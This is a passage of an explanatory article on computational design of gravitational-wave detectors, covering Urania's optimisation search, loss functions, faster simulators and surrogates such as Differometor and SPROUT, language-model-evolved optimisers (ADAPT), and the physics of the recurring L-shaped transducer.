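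Finesse does not follow a pulse of light around the detector. It assumes that the light has settled into a steady state and, as *A matter of perspective* explains, treats the detector as a network of points. At each point, the amplitude of the light has to equal the sum of what arrives from the neighbouring points. A cavity with a perfect end mirror and an input mirror of transmission $T$ needs only one such equation. If light of amplitude $a_{\text{in}}$ arrives from outside, the amplitude $a$ just inside the input mirror satisfies

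$$a = \sqrt{T}\,a_{\text{in}} + \sqrt{1-T}\;e^{i\phi}\,a,$$

where $\phi$ is the phase that the light gains in one round trip. The first term is fresh light coming in and the second is light that has been round once more. Solving for $a$ gives the power inside the cavity relative to the power arriving:

$$\frac{|a|^2}{|a_{\text{in}}|^2} = \frac{T}{\left|1-\sqrt{1-T}\;e^{i\phi}\right|^2}.$$

With $T = 0.014$ and $\phi = 0$, this is the factor of 284 from the previous section. With $\phi = 0.01$, it is only 94. At Voyager's wavelength of 2 µm, moving a mirror by 1.6 nanometres changes $\phi$ by that much. The search is difficult because such a tiny adjustment of one setting can remove two thirds of the light in an arm.

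A whole grid produces hundreds of such equations, which Finesse solves together. *Frequency domain interferometer simulation with higher-order spatial modes*, an early description of the program, notes that the optical problem is completely solved once the amplitudes are known everywhere. The power on each mirror and photodetector follows directly from the amplitudes.

To find the detector's response at a given frequency, the simulation slightly lengthens and shortens the spaces between the optics at that frequency. The horizontal and vertical spaces change 180 degrees out of phase, as they would in a gravitational wave from directly overhead if its wavelength were much longer than the detector. At 5000 Hz, the highest frequency in the study, the wavelength is 60 km and the longest space in the grid is 4 km. The response is the strength of the resulting signal at the readout for a given strain.

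Any long space that contains carrier light will produce some signal, and the search can use it, so nobody has to specify which cavities are the arms.

Finesse calculates quantum noise by tracking how vacuum fluctuations travel from every open port to the readout, using squeezed vacuum wherever the design has a squeezer. A layout with many unused ports tends to score poorly because ordinary vacuum fluctuations enter through each of them.

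Laser noise requires two more calculations, one for fluctuations in the laser's intensity and one for fluctuations in its frequency. Each gives the fraction of a fluctuation that reaches the readout, and Krenn and colleagues multiply this by the noise measured in LIGO's lasers during the third observing run. Voyager would need new lasers with a longer wavelength, so this assumes that their noise would be the same.

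Feng and colleagues, whose simulations combine the same three noises, write the result as

$$S(f) = \frac{\sqrt{N_q^2 + \left(4\times10^{-9}\,D_a\right)^2 + \left(10^{-8} f\,D_f\right)^2}}{D_q}.$$

Here $N_q$ is the quantum noise at the readout and $D_q$ is the response to strain. $D_a$ and $D_f$ are the readout's responses to changes in the laser's amplitude and frequency, and the constants in front of them set the size of the laser noise. The noises add as squares, so the largest dominates. For example, laser noise one third as large as the quantum noise raises the total by only about 5%.

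### From a sensitivity curve to one number

Finesse produces a curve, and an optimiser needs a number. Krenn and colleagues integrate the logarithm of the strain sensitivity from the bottom of the target band, $f_0$, to the top, $f_1$, and add two penalties for excessive light:

$$\text{Loss} = \int_{f_0}^{f_1} \log S(f)\,df \;+\; \alpha\,P_{\text{damage}} \;+\; \beta\,P_{\text{bleach}}.$$

The team set the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by trial.

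The 2023 preprint puts a minus sign in front of the integral. This must be an error if $S$ means noise divided by response, as it does elsewhere in the preprint, because minimising the printed formula would then favour the least sensitive detectors. The group's later work uses the correct sign. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues minimise the mean of $\log S$ plus penalties, and the example code in Artificial Scientist Lab's *Differometor*, a newer simulator, minimises the sum of the logarithms of noise divided by signal.

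Because of the logarithm, halving the noise at any frequency improves the loss by the same amount, whether the noise there was high or low. Without it, the noisiest part of the band would dominate the result. The logarithm also allows trade-offs that an astronomer might not want. A design that is ten times better than Voyager over half of the band and five times worse over the other half still scores better than Voyager, with an average improvement of $\sqrt{10/5} \approx 1.4$. Noise outside the band does not affect the loss.

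Frequency weighting matters most for the broadband target, which spans 20 to 5000 Hz. As written, the integral weights every hertz equally, so the range from 20 to 200 Hz counts for less than 4% of the total. Feng and colleagues, Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues, and the example code in *Differometor* all space their test frequencies logarithmically, which raises that range's share to about 42%. The preprint does not specify the spacing.

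It does specify the number. Krenn and colleagues evaluate each design at 100 frequencies, because with fewer of them Urania found "pathological solutions" with very narrow resonances exactly at the tested points. Simple arithmetic shows why these looked so good. Suppose a resonance lowers the noise by a factor of 1000 at one test frequency and leaves it unchanged everywhere else. With five test frequencies, the average sensitivity seems to improve by a factor of $1000^{1/5} \approx 4$. With a hundred, the improvement is only 7%. (Even a hundred leave gaps. Spread evenly from 800 to 3000 Hz, they are about 22 Hz apart, so a narrow spike of noise between two of them would go unnoticed.)

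### The limits on light and hardware

The ranges for lengths, masses, squeezing and transmission in the previous section apply to each part by itself, so the program can keep them within bounds directly. But the amount of light on an optic depends on the whole detector and is unknown until Finesse has run, so the loss function has to penalize designs with too much light.

| Quantity | Limit | Reason | Enforcement |
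| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light lost at each optic | At least 5 parts per million | Rough estimate of the best current technology | Fixed in the model |
| Light passing through an optic | At most 2 kW | Heat distorts the optic | Penalty |
| Light reflected by an optic | At most 3.5 MW | Keeps the power realistic | Penalty |
| Light on a photodetector | At most 10 mW | Stronger light bleaches the detector | Penalty |

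The first limit may overstate every design's performance, since real mirrors could lose more light. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues assume the lowest possible loss for all parts, reasoning that a higher loss would only worsen performance. This assumption can still skew comparisons between layouts, because those that rely on more mirrors or more round trips will generally suffer more from extra loss.

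In the preprint, each penalty is a smooth step. For an optic with power $p$ passing through it and a cutoff $p_0$, it is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-c\,(p-p_0)}},$$

which is close to 0 well below the cutoff, one half at the cutoff and close to 1 well above it. The constant $c$ sets how abrupt the step is. A smooth step suits an optimiser better than a sudden jump because it has a slope to follow, at least near the cutoff.

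The preprint is inconsistent about where the step lies. Its table of limits gives 2 kW for transmitted light, but its appendix gives a cutoff of 5 kW. If the search used 5 kW with a steep step, a design could send 4 kW through a beamsplitter, twice the limit in the table, with almost no penalty. Anyone who wants to build one of the designs should check its optical powers separately.

The smooth step is also nearly flat far above the cutoff. Reducing the power through an optic from 1 MW to 900 kW barely changes the penalty, so the penalty does not guide the optimiser towards lower power. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues fixed this by adding a slope, so that the penalty starts at 10 just above the limit and keeps growing with the logarithm of the power. No realistic gain in sensitivity could offset a penalty of 10. Feng and colleagues chose a gentler penalty, $1 - p_0/p$, which is only 0.01 for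 a power 1% over the limit. A gain in sensitivity could easily outweigh that, so they test separately whether the finished design stays within every limit.

### Why Voyager was re-optimised

Krenn and colleagues needed a baseline for judging the loss of a new design, so they re-optimised Voyager's more than 50 settings for each band. They used gradient-based methods for this too.

In the low-frequency band, 10 to 30 Hz, the best design is up to 9.5 times as sensitive as the original Voyager but only up to 2.2 times as sensitive as the re-optimised one. Most of the new layout's apparent advantage over the original therefore comes from tuning that Voyager could have had as well.

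The comparison is fair only if the team found nearly the best settings for Voyager, which is hard to guarantee. *Differometor* includes an example that starts from random settings for the Voyager layout and optimises them for the broadband target. In a few quick tests, only about a third of the runs beat the original Voyager's sensitivity, even though the example ignores the power limits (the documentation warns that such a solution "probably burns the mirrors"). So a single run is not enough to find good settings. Krenn and colleagues describe their optimisation as extensive but don't give the number of runs. A small advantage over the baseline is weaker evidence for a better layout than a large one.

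### How Urania searches

Urania runs many local searches that share a pool of designs. Each search starts from one design and makes small changes that improve it. On its own, a search usually ends in a local minimum, a design that every small change makes worse even though much better designs exist elsewhere. The pool provides other designs to start from.

The pool begins with thousands of grids. Some have entirely random settings, and some runs also include designs that Urania found earlier for a different frequency band. A design for supernovae may contain a mirror arrangement that is also useful for neutron stars.

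Urania then picks a design from the pool. It favours good designs without always taking the best, using a Boltzmann distribution, which physicists use to describe how likely a hot system is to be in a state of a given energy. With the loss in place of the energy, the chance of picking design $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{-\text{Loss}_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-\text{Loss}_j/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ plays the part of temperature. Suppose that the pool holds three designs, each with a loss higher than the last by exactly $\tau$. Their chances are then about 67%, 24% and 9%. A very small $\tau$ would send nearly all the computing time to the leading design, and a very large one would spread it evenly, including over hopeless cases. The preprint does not give the value that the team used.

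Urania adds a little random noise to the chosen design's settings before improving it. If the design was stuck in a shallow local minimum, the noise may push it out, and the local search can then continue in another direction.

Urania runs about 1000 local searches in parallel, each using a version of the BFGS algorithm adapted to keep the settings within their allowed ranges. BFGS is named after Broyden, Fletcher, Goldfarb and Shanno, who each published it in 1970. It needs the gradient of the loss, a list of numbers that describe how a small change in each setting affects the loss.

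The simplest way to use a gradient is to step directly downhill, but this works poorly when some settings matter much more than others. For example, the function $x^2 + 100y^2$ is lowest at $x = y = 0$. At $x = 10$, $y = 1$, its gradient is $(20, 200)$, so the steepest way down runs almost entirely along $y$, although the minimum is ten times farther away along $x$. The gradient doesn't include the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, which is 2 along $x$ and 200 along $y$. Dividing each slope by its curvature gives the correct distances, 10 and 1, so a single step reaches the minimum. A detector has the same problem in an extreme form, because its settings include lengths of kilometres and mirror positions that matter to a nanometre.

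With 187 settings, the curvature is a table of 187 × 187 numbers (the Hessian matrix), since the slope for one setting can depend on all the others. Calculating this matrix directly would take far too many simulations, so BFGS estimates its inverse from gradients it already has. For a single setting, if a step of length 4 reduces the slope from 20 to 12, the curvature is about $8/4 = 2$, and the minimum should be another $12/2 = 6$ away. BFGS does the equivalent for all the settings at once and improves its estimate after every step.

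When a local search finds better settings for a design, the improved version replaces the old one in the pool. Urania then picks again. It somewhat resembles evolutionary algorithms, which also keep a population and favour its best members, but Urania as described does not combine parts of two designs into a new one.

According to the project page of Caltech Experimental Gravity, Urania computes exact gradients through the whole interferometer, but the group's papers suggest that it approximates them numerically. Finesse gives a detector's sensitivity but not the derivatives, as Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues note, and the preprint lists a simulator that provides both as an idea for a future project. Klimesch and Krenn (2025), in *A Differentiable Interferometer Simulator for the Computational Design of Gravitational Wave Dectectors*, name "numerical gradient approximation" as a bottleneck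 of such searches. The project page also describes a different loss, based on the volume of space in which a detector could observe a source, and a different set of noises, which includes thermal noise but not laser noise. The page may describe a later or intended version, so the papers are the better guide to the published designs.

A numerical gradient comes from changing one setting slightly, running the simulator again and dividing the change in the loss by the change in the setting:

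$$\frac{\partial\,\text{Loss}}{\partial x_k} \approx \frac{\text{Loss}(x_k + \epsilon) - \text{Loss}(x_k)}{\epsilon}.$$

This takes one extra simulation for each setting. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues put one simulation at about 1.2 seconds for a 3×3 grid with 169 settings, so a single gradient takes more than three minutes. If $\epsilon$ is too large, it can step over a resonance only a nanometre wide, and if it is too small, rounding errors spoil the result.

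### Sudden jumps and the cost of the search

Krenn and colleagues plotted how the loss fell for five of the best designs for neutron-star signals at 2 to 3 kHz. Long periods with almost no improvement alternated with sudden drops, which the team calls phase transitions, by analogy with abrupt changes such as water freezing. They interpret each drop as Urania finding a better strategy, which the search then exploits as far as possible.

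The cavity formula suggests one way the loss could stay flat and then drop suddenly. When $T = 0.014$, light builds up strongly in only about 0.2% of the full range of $\phi$, and elsewhere the cavity is nearly dark. Small changes to a dark cavity hardly affect the detector, so the loss stays flat. Near resonance, each improvement increases the benefit of the next, and the loss falls quickly. With a leakier mirror ($T = 0.5$), the resonance covers about 11% of the range, so a search could find the resonance with such a mirror first and then reduce the transmission. The loss curves alone are not enough to tell whether a given jump came from a new physical strategy or from random noise pushing a design into a better minimum, so someone has to compare the designs before and after the jump.

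The jumps also make it hard to know when to stop, because a long flat stretch doesn't mean that the search has finished.

The whole project used about 1.5 million CPU-hours, which is 171 years on one processor or about two months on a thousand. At 1.2 seconds per simulation, that is enough time for 4.5 billion simulations, or about 26 million gradients of a 3×3 grid. The real numbers are probably lower, since bigger grids take longer to simulate. The search produced at least 50 designs that beat the re-optimised Voyager, using an average of up to 30,000 CPU-hours per design. Krenn and colleagues attribute the long computing time to the simulator and suggest faster replacements, which they and others have since built.

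### Simplifying the designs

A design straight from the grid can have well over a hundred settings, and many of its optics do nothing useful. Nobody would build it in that form, and it is very hard to see how it works.

Urania removes some unnecessary parts from designs during the search. While the local searches run, it picks designs from the pool, again favoring good ones, and tries removing parts at random. If the sensitivity stays the same, Urania adds the simpler version to the pool alongside the original. Simpler designs have fewer settings, so computing each gradient takes fewer simulations.

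The team then simplified the most promising designs with an automatic procedure. It sets the transmission of each optic to its highest or lowest permitted value and keeps the change if it has little effect on the sensitivity. It tests the spaces between optics in the same way and removes those that make no difference. The procedure typically removes all but a few of the lasers and squeezers.

Testing parts one by one can miss pairs that could be removed together. Two mirrors may form a cavity that contributes nothing, yet removing only one of them can change the phase of the light elsewhere and ruin the detector. A person has to find such cases by recognising what a group of parts does, and the next changes rely on that kind of understanding.

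The first of these replaces parts of the grid with lasers. Some regions contain plenty of carrier light but hardly any signal compared with the arms, so they only deliver steady light to the rest of the detector. A laser with the same power and phase can replace the whole region. In a real detector, that laser would have to stay precisely synchronized with the others, so this simplification introduces a new difficulty.

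Long cavities can also be shortened. A cavity that filters light has a linewidth, the range of frequencies that it lets in. For an input mirror of transmission $T$, a nearly perfect second mirror and a length $L$, the linewidth is approximately

$$\frac{cT}{4\pi L}.$$

A 3 km cavity with $T = 1\%$ and a 300 m cavity with $T = 0.1\%$ both have a linewidth of about 80 Hz, but the shorter one would be far cheaper to house. It also has ten times the finesse, a measure of how many round trips the light makes, and light is lost on each trip. If each mirror loses 5 parts per million, a round trip loses 10 parts per million, which is 0.1% of the longer cavity's input transmission but 1% of the shorter one's. The shorter cavity therefore wastes roughly ten times as much of the light near resonance, and this loss weakens any squeezing.

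The team also removed the short, leaky cavities that the search had added only to shift the phase of the light, and put single mirrors in the right positions instead. After removing most of the settings, they optimised the rest again.

A simplified design may differ in sensitivity from the one Urania originally found. For the neutron-star design, Krenn and colleagues accepted a factor-of-two loss in sensitivity to get a layout that was simple enough. They also had to repeat the optimisation with a minimum length of 5 m instead of 10 cm, because the simplified designs had too much thermal noise.

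### What kind of AI Urania is

Urania uses numerical optimisation. It combines an algorithm from 1970 with a pool of designs and rules for choosing among them and removing parts. It has no neural network, language model or other trained model, and it does not learn from data, unless reusing old designs as starting points counts. All its physics comes from Finesse.

Krenn and colleagues call the method artificial intelligence in the preprint, and "an intelligent computational strategy" and a "super-human algorithm" in a shorter abstract for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The most informative description, that the methods are inspired by modern machine learning, comes from a Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light press release carried by the German science news service idw. As in training a neural network, the search starts with a flexible template that has many more adjustable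 numbers than the result needs, follows gradients to improve them all together, and removes what turns out to be unnecessary.

Whether Urania counts as AI depends on the definition. Computer scientists have long counted search programs such as chess engines as AI, and Urania qualifies by that standard. Urania cannot produce explanations of its designs, though, so people had to work out afterwards why they perform well.

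Reinforcement learning, another family of AI methods, would train a program by trial and error to make good design decisions. Caltech Experimental Gravity argues against it here because following gradients takes far fewer simulations when gradients are available. The argument is weaker for numerical gradients, each of which requires more than a hundred simulations, but a gradient still shows which way to adjust every setting, which a single trial does not.

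Krenn and colleagues expect the approach to work wherever a problem has an enormous number of possible designs, a reliable and reasonably fast simulator, and a clear measure of success. For gravitational-wave detectors, the simulator's speed is the weakest point. Later projects use trained models to address this. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues train a neural network to imitate the Finesse simulator, and Feng and colleagues use language models to improve the search procedure itself.

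## Making the search faster

The slowest part of Urania's search is the numerical gradient, which needs an extra run of Finesse for every setting. Larger grids lose time twice, because they have more settings and because each run takes longer. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues measured both effects on reduced versions of the universal interferometer:

| Grid | Settings | Runs per gradient | Time per run | Time per gradient |
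| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1×1 | 29 | 30 | 0.2 s | 6 s |
| 2×2 | 85 | 86 | 0.6 s | 52 s |
| 3×3 | 169 | 170 | 1.2 s | 204 s |

At 204 seconds per gradient, a search can take only about 2,100 steps in five days. Urania runs a thousand searches in parallel, which speeds up the whole project but not any single search.

Researchers have tried replacing the simulator with a fast imitation, rewriting the simulator to compute gradients itself, and making better use of a limited number of gradients.

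### A neural network in place of the simulator

In November 2025, Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues described SPROUT, a program built around a neural network that approximates Finesse, known as a surrogate. The network takes the settings for a grid and predicts the strain sensitivity at 101 frequencies from 1 Hz to 10 kHz, plus the light power on every optic, which shows whether the design stays within the limits. The network's gradient is quick to compute, and a GPU can process many designs at once. For the 3×3 grid, one GPU advances 20,000 designs by one optimization step in under 0.3 seconds.

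Detectors are hard to imitate because changing a single setting can alter the output by up to ten orders of magnitude. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions and blur narrow features such as resonances. To counter this, the team passes the inputs through rapidly varying sine functions before they reach the main part of the network, a transformer, which is the type of network behind language models.

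The first training set consists of a million designs with random settings, simulated with Finesse. It is poor training data because more than 95% of the designs exceed the power limits, usually by sending too much light to the photodetector. SPROUT then uses the network's gradients to improve 200,000 designs over 16,384 steps, saving five versions of each along the way. Finesse checks the resulting million designs, and training continues on the old and new data together. The team ran five such rounds.

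The check matters because the optimiser selects designs that the network rates highly, and some of them rate highly only because of errors in the network. Training on the true values corrects those errors. The checks are also independent of one another, so they can run in parallel on any number of processors, whereas each step of an ordinary search can start only after the previous one finishes.

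Even the first network, trained only on random designs, led to designs far better than any in its training data. The table compares the best designs after all five rounds with the best from five days of direct search using Finesse and numerical gradients. Sensitivities are given per root hertz, averaged over the whole frequency range.

| | 1×1 grid | 2×2 grid | 3×3 grid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
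| Best sensitivity, direct search | 2.3 × 10⁻²⁴ | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 1.7 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Best sensitivity, SPROUT | 1.1 × 10⁻²³ | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ | 7.9 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Finesse runs, direct search | 561 million | 189 million | 95 million |
| Finesse runs, SPROUT | 6.6 million | 6.6 million | 6.6 million |
| Total time, SPROUT | 9 h | 16 h | 26 h |

On the 3×3 grid, SPROUT's best design is about 200 times more sensitive than the best from direct search. Direct search does better on the smallest grid, where gradients take little compute to calculate, and its best design there is almost five times more sensitive than SPROUT's.

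That small-grid design is also the best in the table. A 3×3 grid with most of its optics made transparent should come close to it, so SPROUT probably missed much better designs on the larger grids. The comparison is also weak evidence about Urania, because the direct search didn't use Urania's shared pool or its BFGS algorithm. It started from 256 random designs and improved each one separately. SPROUT used the same 256 processor cores plus 11 GPUs.

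The detectors were also simpler than Urania's. They had no squeezers or Faraday isolators, and their mirrors had infinite mass, which eliminates radiation-pressure noise. The sensitivities in the table therefore can't be compared with Voyager's. Each network works for only one grid, with fixed beamsplitter orientations and a fixed photodetector position. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues say that matching the best detectors will require other components and layouts.

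A graph neural network could in principle handle several layouts. *Graph Neural Networks for Interferometer Simulations* (Kannan, Papalexakis and colleagues, 2025) represents an interferometer as a graph whose points stand for the light arriving at or leaving each side of a mirror. The training data, simulated with Finesse, includes curved mirrors and imperfect beam shapes, which Urania's model leaves out. The networks predict the power and intensity pattern of the light, but not the detector's sensitivity.

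Predicting the powers takes 0.018 seconds, compared with 2.9 seconds for Finesse and 14.9 for SIS, another simulator. The 815-fold speed-up given in the paper's abstract roughly matches the comparison with SIS. The gain over Finesse is about 160-fold. In a short optimisation of a single cavity, the gain over Finesse fell to a factor of three (171 seconds to 54), because converting Finesse's description into a graph took up most of the time.

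A network trained only on single cavities failed completely on an arm cavity with signal recycling. When 4,000 of its 24,000 training examples were simulations of this larger layout, the network was about as accurate there as one trained only on that layout. This is a problem for a search meant to find unfamiliar layouts, because someone would have to simulate many examples of a new layout before trusting the predictions. It matters much less for tuning a known layout.

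### A simulator that computes its own gradients

At a meeting in Crete in June 2025, Klimesch and Krenn presented another way to speed up the search, a simulator called Differometor that they wrote with Drori and Adhikari. Its design closely follows that of Finesse, but it runs in JAX, a Python framework that can differentiate a program automatically.

Automatic differentiation works because even a complex program consists of simple operations with known derivatives. The computer can apply the chain rule to these operations repeatedly and calculate the whole program's derivatives to nearly machine precision, according to *GWFAST* (2022), which describes another JAX-based gravitational-wave code.

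The cavity formula from the previous section makes a small example. With $r=\sqrt{1-T}$, a program can calculate the power gain $G$ in three steps:

$$a=\cos\phi,\qquad b=1+r^2-2ra,\qquad G=\frac{T}{b}.$$

For $T=0.014$ and $\phi=0.01$, the gain is 94. Each step also has a simple derivative:

$$\frac{da}{d\phi}=-\sin\phi\approx-0.0100,\qquad \frac{db}{da}=-2r\approx-1.99,\qquad \frac{dG}{db}=-\frac{T}{b^2}\approx-634{,}000.$$

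Their product is the slope of the gain with respect to the phase, about −12,600. A numerical gradient that changes $\phi$ by 0.01 gives −6,300, half the true value, because the step goes too far down the side of the resonance. A step of 0.001 gives −11,600, which is still 8% off. Automatic differentiation avoids this error because it doesn't use a step size.

The larger benefit comes from working backwards from the result. The program calculates $dG/db$ once and uses it for the slopes with respect to both $T$ and $\phi$. For a full detector, one backward pass gives the slopes for every setting and takes about as much computation as the simulation itself, whether there are two settings or 169.

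JAX also compiles the program and can run it on a GPU. Artificial Scientist Lab reports that optimisations with Differometor can be up to 160 times faster than with Finesse and numerical gradients. The measurement compares an Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 GPU with an Intel Xeon processor, so some of the gain comes from the hardware. The earlier Voyager example takes about two minutes per run. Differometor's sensitivity curves for a simplified Advanced LIGO agree closely with those from Finesse.

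Urania's search took 1.5 million CPU-hours. With the full 160-fold speed-up, it would take about 9,400 GPU-hours, or roughly six weeks on ten GPUs. This estimate is rough because the speed-up depends on the number of settings and on the processors Urania used.

Differometor looks like the better tool for this problem. It needs no training data and can simulate any layout built from its components, which include squeezers and mirrors that move under the pressure of light. A surrogate makes more sense where a differentiable simulator does not exist or would be too slow. That may be the case for detailed models of distorted beams, which Differometor cannot represent because it treats light as plane waves.

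A search with faster gradients can still get stuck in local minima or on flat stretches, so the choice of starting point and search method still matters. *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, by Klimesch and Krenn, proposes detector design as a test problem for optimisation algorithms. *Differometor Benchmark*, a Python package on PyPI, lets people run their own algorithms on this problem, counts the evaluations and enforces a budget.

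### Language models that rewrite the search

Feng and colleagues used this package to build and test ADAPT, which they described in October 2026. ADAPT has four hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU to find the best settings for a given 3×3 grid. It does not change the 21 symbols that describe the grid's cells and light sources.

The team used language models only to develop ADAPT. It ran GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in four existing workflows for evolving computer programs: GEPA, OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and ASI. In each round, a model receives the current search program with its measured results and writes a revised version that tests one idea. The workflow runs the new program on a set of development layouts and keeps it for comparison if it does well. A program's final score comes only from the simulator. After development, the team froze the programs and used no language model in the final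 test.

To choose starting settings for a new grid, ADAPT compares the grid's symbols, position by position, with those of 15,409 earlier designs and finds the 64 most similar. A beamsplitter facing the wrong way counts as a quarter of a mismatch, and an isolator in place of a beamsplitter counts as a full one. ADAPT then copies the settings of matching parts and fills in the rest with typical values from its training data.

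It then evaluates all 64 candidates once and keeps eight: the four best, plus four chosen to be as different as possible from those already selected. It optimises each of the eight for three minutes and the best two for another 18 minutes, then uses the winner as the starting point for the remaining time. The language models developed this schedule themselves, after a first version that took only the best of the 64.

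The schedule also sets aside an hour for a separate run that does not start from the library, to guard against relying too heavily on old designs. However, the written procedure always picks the final starting point from the two library-based runs, so it is unclear how the separate run would help. Together, the trial runs take two of the four hours.

**How to search.** The second program is a modified version of Adam, a standard optimiser for training neural networks. Adam averages recent gradients to smooth out the direction of travel and adjusts the step size separately for each setting. The evolved version has a shorter memory, with an average lag of 2.3 steps instead of the usual 9, and it discards any step that produces an invalid number. It also multiplies each step by

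$$0.05+0.95\,r^2,$$

where $r$ is the fraction of the time left. The steps shrink to 29% of their normal size at half-time and 5% at the end. These are sensible changes that an experienced programmer might also have tried.

Feng and colleagues tested ADAPT on eight grids that they had not used in its library or development. The loss is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of a design's strain sensitivity to a fixed reference curve, averaged over 100 frequencies from 20 to 5000 Hz. Raising 10 to the power of the loss converts it back to a ratio, where 1 matches the reference and lower is better.

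| Method | Mean loss | Sensitivity relative to reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ADAPT | 0.204 | 1.6 |
| ADAPT's starting points, ordinary Adam | 0.256 | 1.8 |
| ADAPT developed without science-specific instructions | 0.303 | 2.0 |
| One similar library design, optimiser evolved with GEPA | 0.423 | 2.6 |
| NAAdam, the best classical optimiser | 0.452 | 2.8 |
| GEPA, the best general agent method | 0.540 | 3.5 |
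| Ordinary Adam | 0.776 | 6.0 |

ADAPT had a lower loss than every classical optimiser and general agent method on all eight grids, although its lead over GEPA on one grid was only 0.002. The paper reports a 54.9% reduction in loss compared with NAAdam for the same four hours of computing. Because the loss is a logarithm, the noise relative to the signal falls by less, about 43%.

Most of the improvement comes from the starting points. With them, ordinary Adam already reaches a loss of 0.256, and the evolved optimiser reduces the noise by only about another 11%. Starting from a single similar design in the library helps much less than holding a staged competition between several. On one of the eight grids, ordinary Adam kept most of the initial structure and reached a loss of 0.666, while ADAPT turned off three light sources that contributed almost nothing and reached 0.155.

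The test does not show how much of the difference is due to chance. The published spread of ±0.101 describes variation between the eight grids, and Feng and colleagues caution that it does not measure how much repeated runs would vary. The four-hour budget also excludes development, where testing a single new selection program could take up to 16 GPU-hours.

The test is evidence that ADAPT is a better way to tune detectors, but all eight of its final designs were less sensitive than the reference. The best had a loss of 0.075, or 19% more noise relative to the signal. The test was run entirely in simulation. A natural next step would be to let a program like ADAPT choose the 21 symbols too, and compare its designs with Urania's.

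### Choosing the site and keeping the L

*Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks* (Lanchares, Mornas and colleagues, 2026) describes IfoScout, a program published in July that keeps the conventional L-shaped layout and searches instead for where to build it. IfoScout selects the position, arm length and orientation of two detectors in the Spanish countryside, then tunes the curvature of the arm mirrors.

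The first stage uses reinforcement learning because roads, villages and hills don't provide a useful gradient for an optimiser to follow. The program moves the corner and one end of each L around a map in small or large steps. It gets a reward for longer arms and penalties for road crossings, tunnels and bridges, with especially heavy penalties for running through a village or a river. Training took less than an hour on 64 processors. The researchers then picked three pairs of detectors from the best results and shifted some of them by up to 500 metres.

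The second stage uses gradients. Lanchares and colleagues translated PyGWINC, LIGO's noise calculator, into a differentiable form. Starting from Advanced LIGO's design, the program adjusts the mirror curvatures to maximise the distance at which the detector could pick up merging neutron stars. This takes about a minute on a laptop.

The largest design, with two 22 km arms, has a calculated range of 1,160 megaparsecs (about 3.8 billion light-years), compared with 195 megaparsecs for Advanced LIGO and 347 for its planned A+ upgrade. The improvement over Advanced LIGO is mostly due to length, since the arms are 5.5 times as long and the range is about six times as great. Urania's designs, however, have to gain their sensitivity within 4 km.

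Tunnels would hold 26 km of this detector's 44 km of arms. That figure is provisional because the site search treats the Earth as flat. A straight beam that starts level at one end of a 22 km arm would be about 38 metres too high at the other, and IfoScout counts a tunnel or a bridge when the height difference exceeds 5 metres.

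## The L-shaped layout that most of the designs share

IfoScout keeps LIGO's Michelson layout and searches for a better place to put it. Urania could drop that layout and usually did. Krenn and colleagues studied several of Urania's best designs in detail and found the same unusual transducer in the vast majority of them. The transducer is the part of a detector that turns a gravitational wave into a change in light.

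Like LIGO, this transducer would have two long arms at right angles. LIGO's single laser sits near the corner and feeds both arms, whereas in Urania's version each arm has its own laser at the far end, which shines in through the back of the end mirror. Each arm is a cavity between this highly reflective end mirror and a more transparent inner mirror near the corner. Light that leaks out through the two inner mirrors meets at a corner beamsplitter, which reflects most of it from one arm into the other. In the broadband design, the beamsplitter transmits only 4.8% of the light.

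The inner mirrors keep the full power of the arms away from the beamsplitter at the corner. If 3 MW hit the beamsplitter directly, 144 kW would pass through it, well above the search's limit of 2 kW.

### How the signal separates from the laser light

Caltech Experimental Gravity describes a beamsplitter as multiplying the light's amplitude by $r$ on reflection and by $it$ on transmission, where $i$ represents a quarter-cycle phase shift. No light is lost, so $r^2+t^2=1$. A power transmission of 4.8% gives $t\approx0.219$ and $r\approx0.976$.

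Suppose that the two lasers are exactly half a cycle out of step. The carrier light then reaches the corner with amplitude $A$ from one arm and $-A$ from the other. A gravitational wave lengthens the first arm and shortens the second, so the phase of the light changes by $\varphi$ in one and $-\varphi$ in the other. For a small $\varphi$,

$$A e^{i\varphi}\approx A+i\varphi A,\qquad -A e^{-i\varphi}\approx -A+i\varphi A.$$

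The carriers have opposite signs, but the signals have the same sign, because the second arm reverses both the amplitude and the phase shift. Each of the two outputs, or ports, receives the light that the beamsplitter transmits from one arm:

$$\text{port 1: } it\,(A+i\varphi A),\qquad \text{port 2: } it\,(-A+i\varphi A).$$

A highly reflective mirror can now close port 2. It returns the light to the beamsplitter, which reflects most of it out through port 1. If the mirror is at the right distance, the total there is

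$$it\left[(1-r)A+(1+r)\,i\varphi A\right].$$

With $r=0.976$ and the same light in the arms, closing the port reduces the carrier power at the open port to about 0.06% of its earlier value and makes the signal power there 3.9 times as large. The remaining carrier disappears if one arm's light is 2.4% weaker than the other's. The broadband design uses this method. The supernova and neutron-star designs leave both ports open and use the escaping carrier to power further cavities.

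The beamsplitter is oriented to reflect light from one arm into the other. If it were turned the other way, it would reflect that light out of the L. The two carriers would then leave as $A(r-it)$ and $-A(r-it)$, and the signal in each port would be $i\varphi A(r+it)$. These signs would work just as well, but all the light would leave at once, so the corner would recycle none of it.

### One beamsplitter in place of two recycling mirrors

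Krenn and colleagues point out that the corner beamsplitter performs the functions of both LIGO's power-recycling mirror and its signal-recycling mirror. When the first arm sends out a carrier $A$, it gets back $-rA$ from the other arm, with the sign reversed, but when it sends out a signal $i\varphi A$, it gets back $r\,i\varphi A$, with the sign unchanged. The corner therefore acts as a mirror whose position differs by a quarter of a wavelength for the two kinds of light.

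The effect on the arms is large. An inner mirror of transmission $T_i$ and a corner beamsplitter of transmission $T_c$ together behave like a single mirror with transmission

$$\frac{T_iT_c}{\left(1\pm\sqrt{(1-T_i)(1-T_c)}\right)^2}.$$

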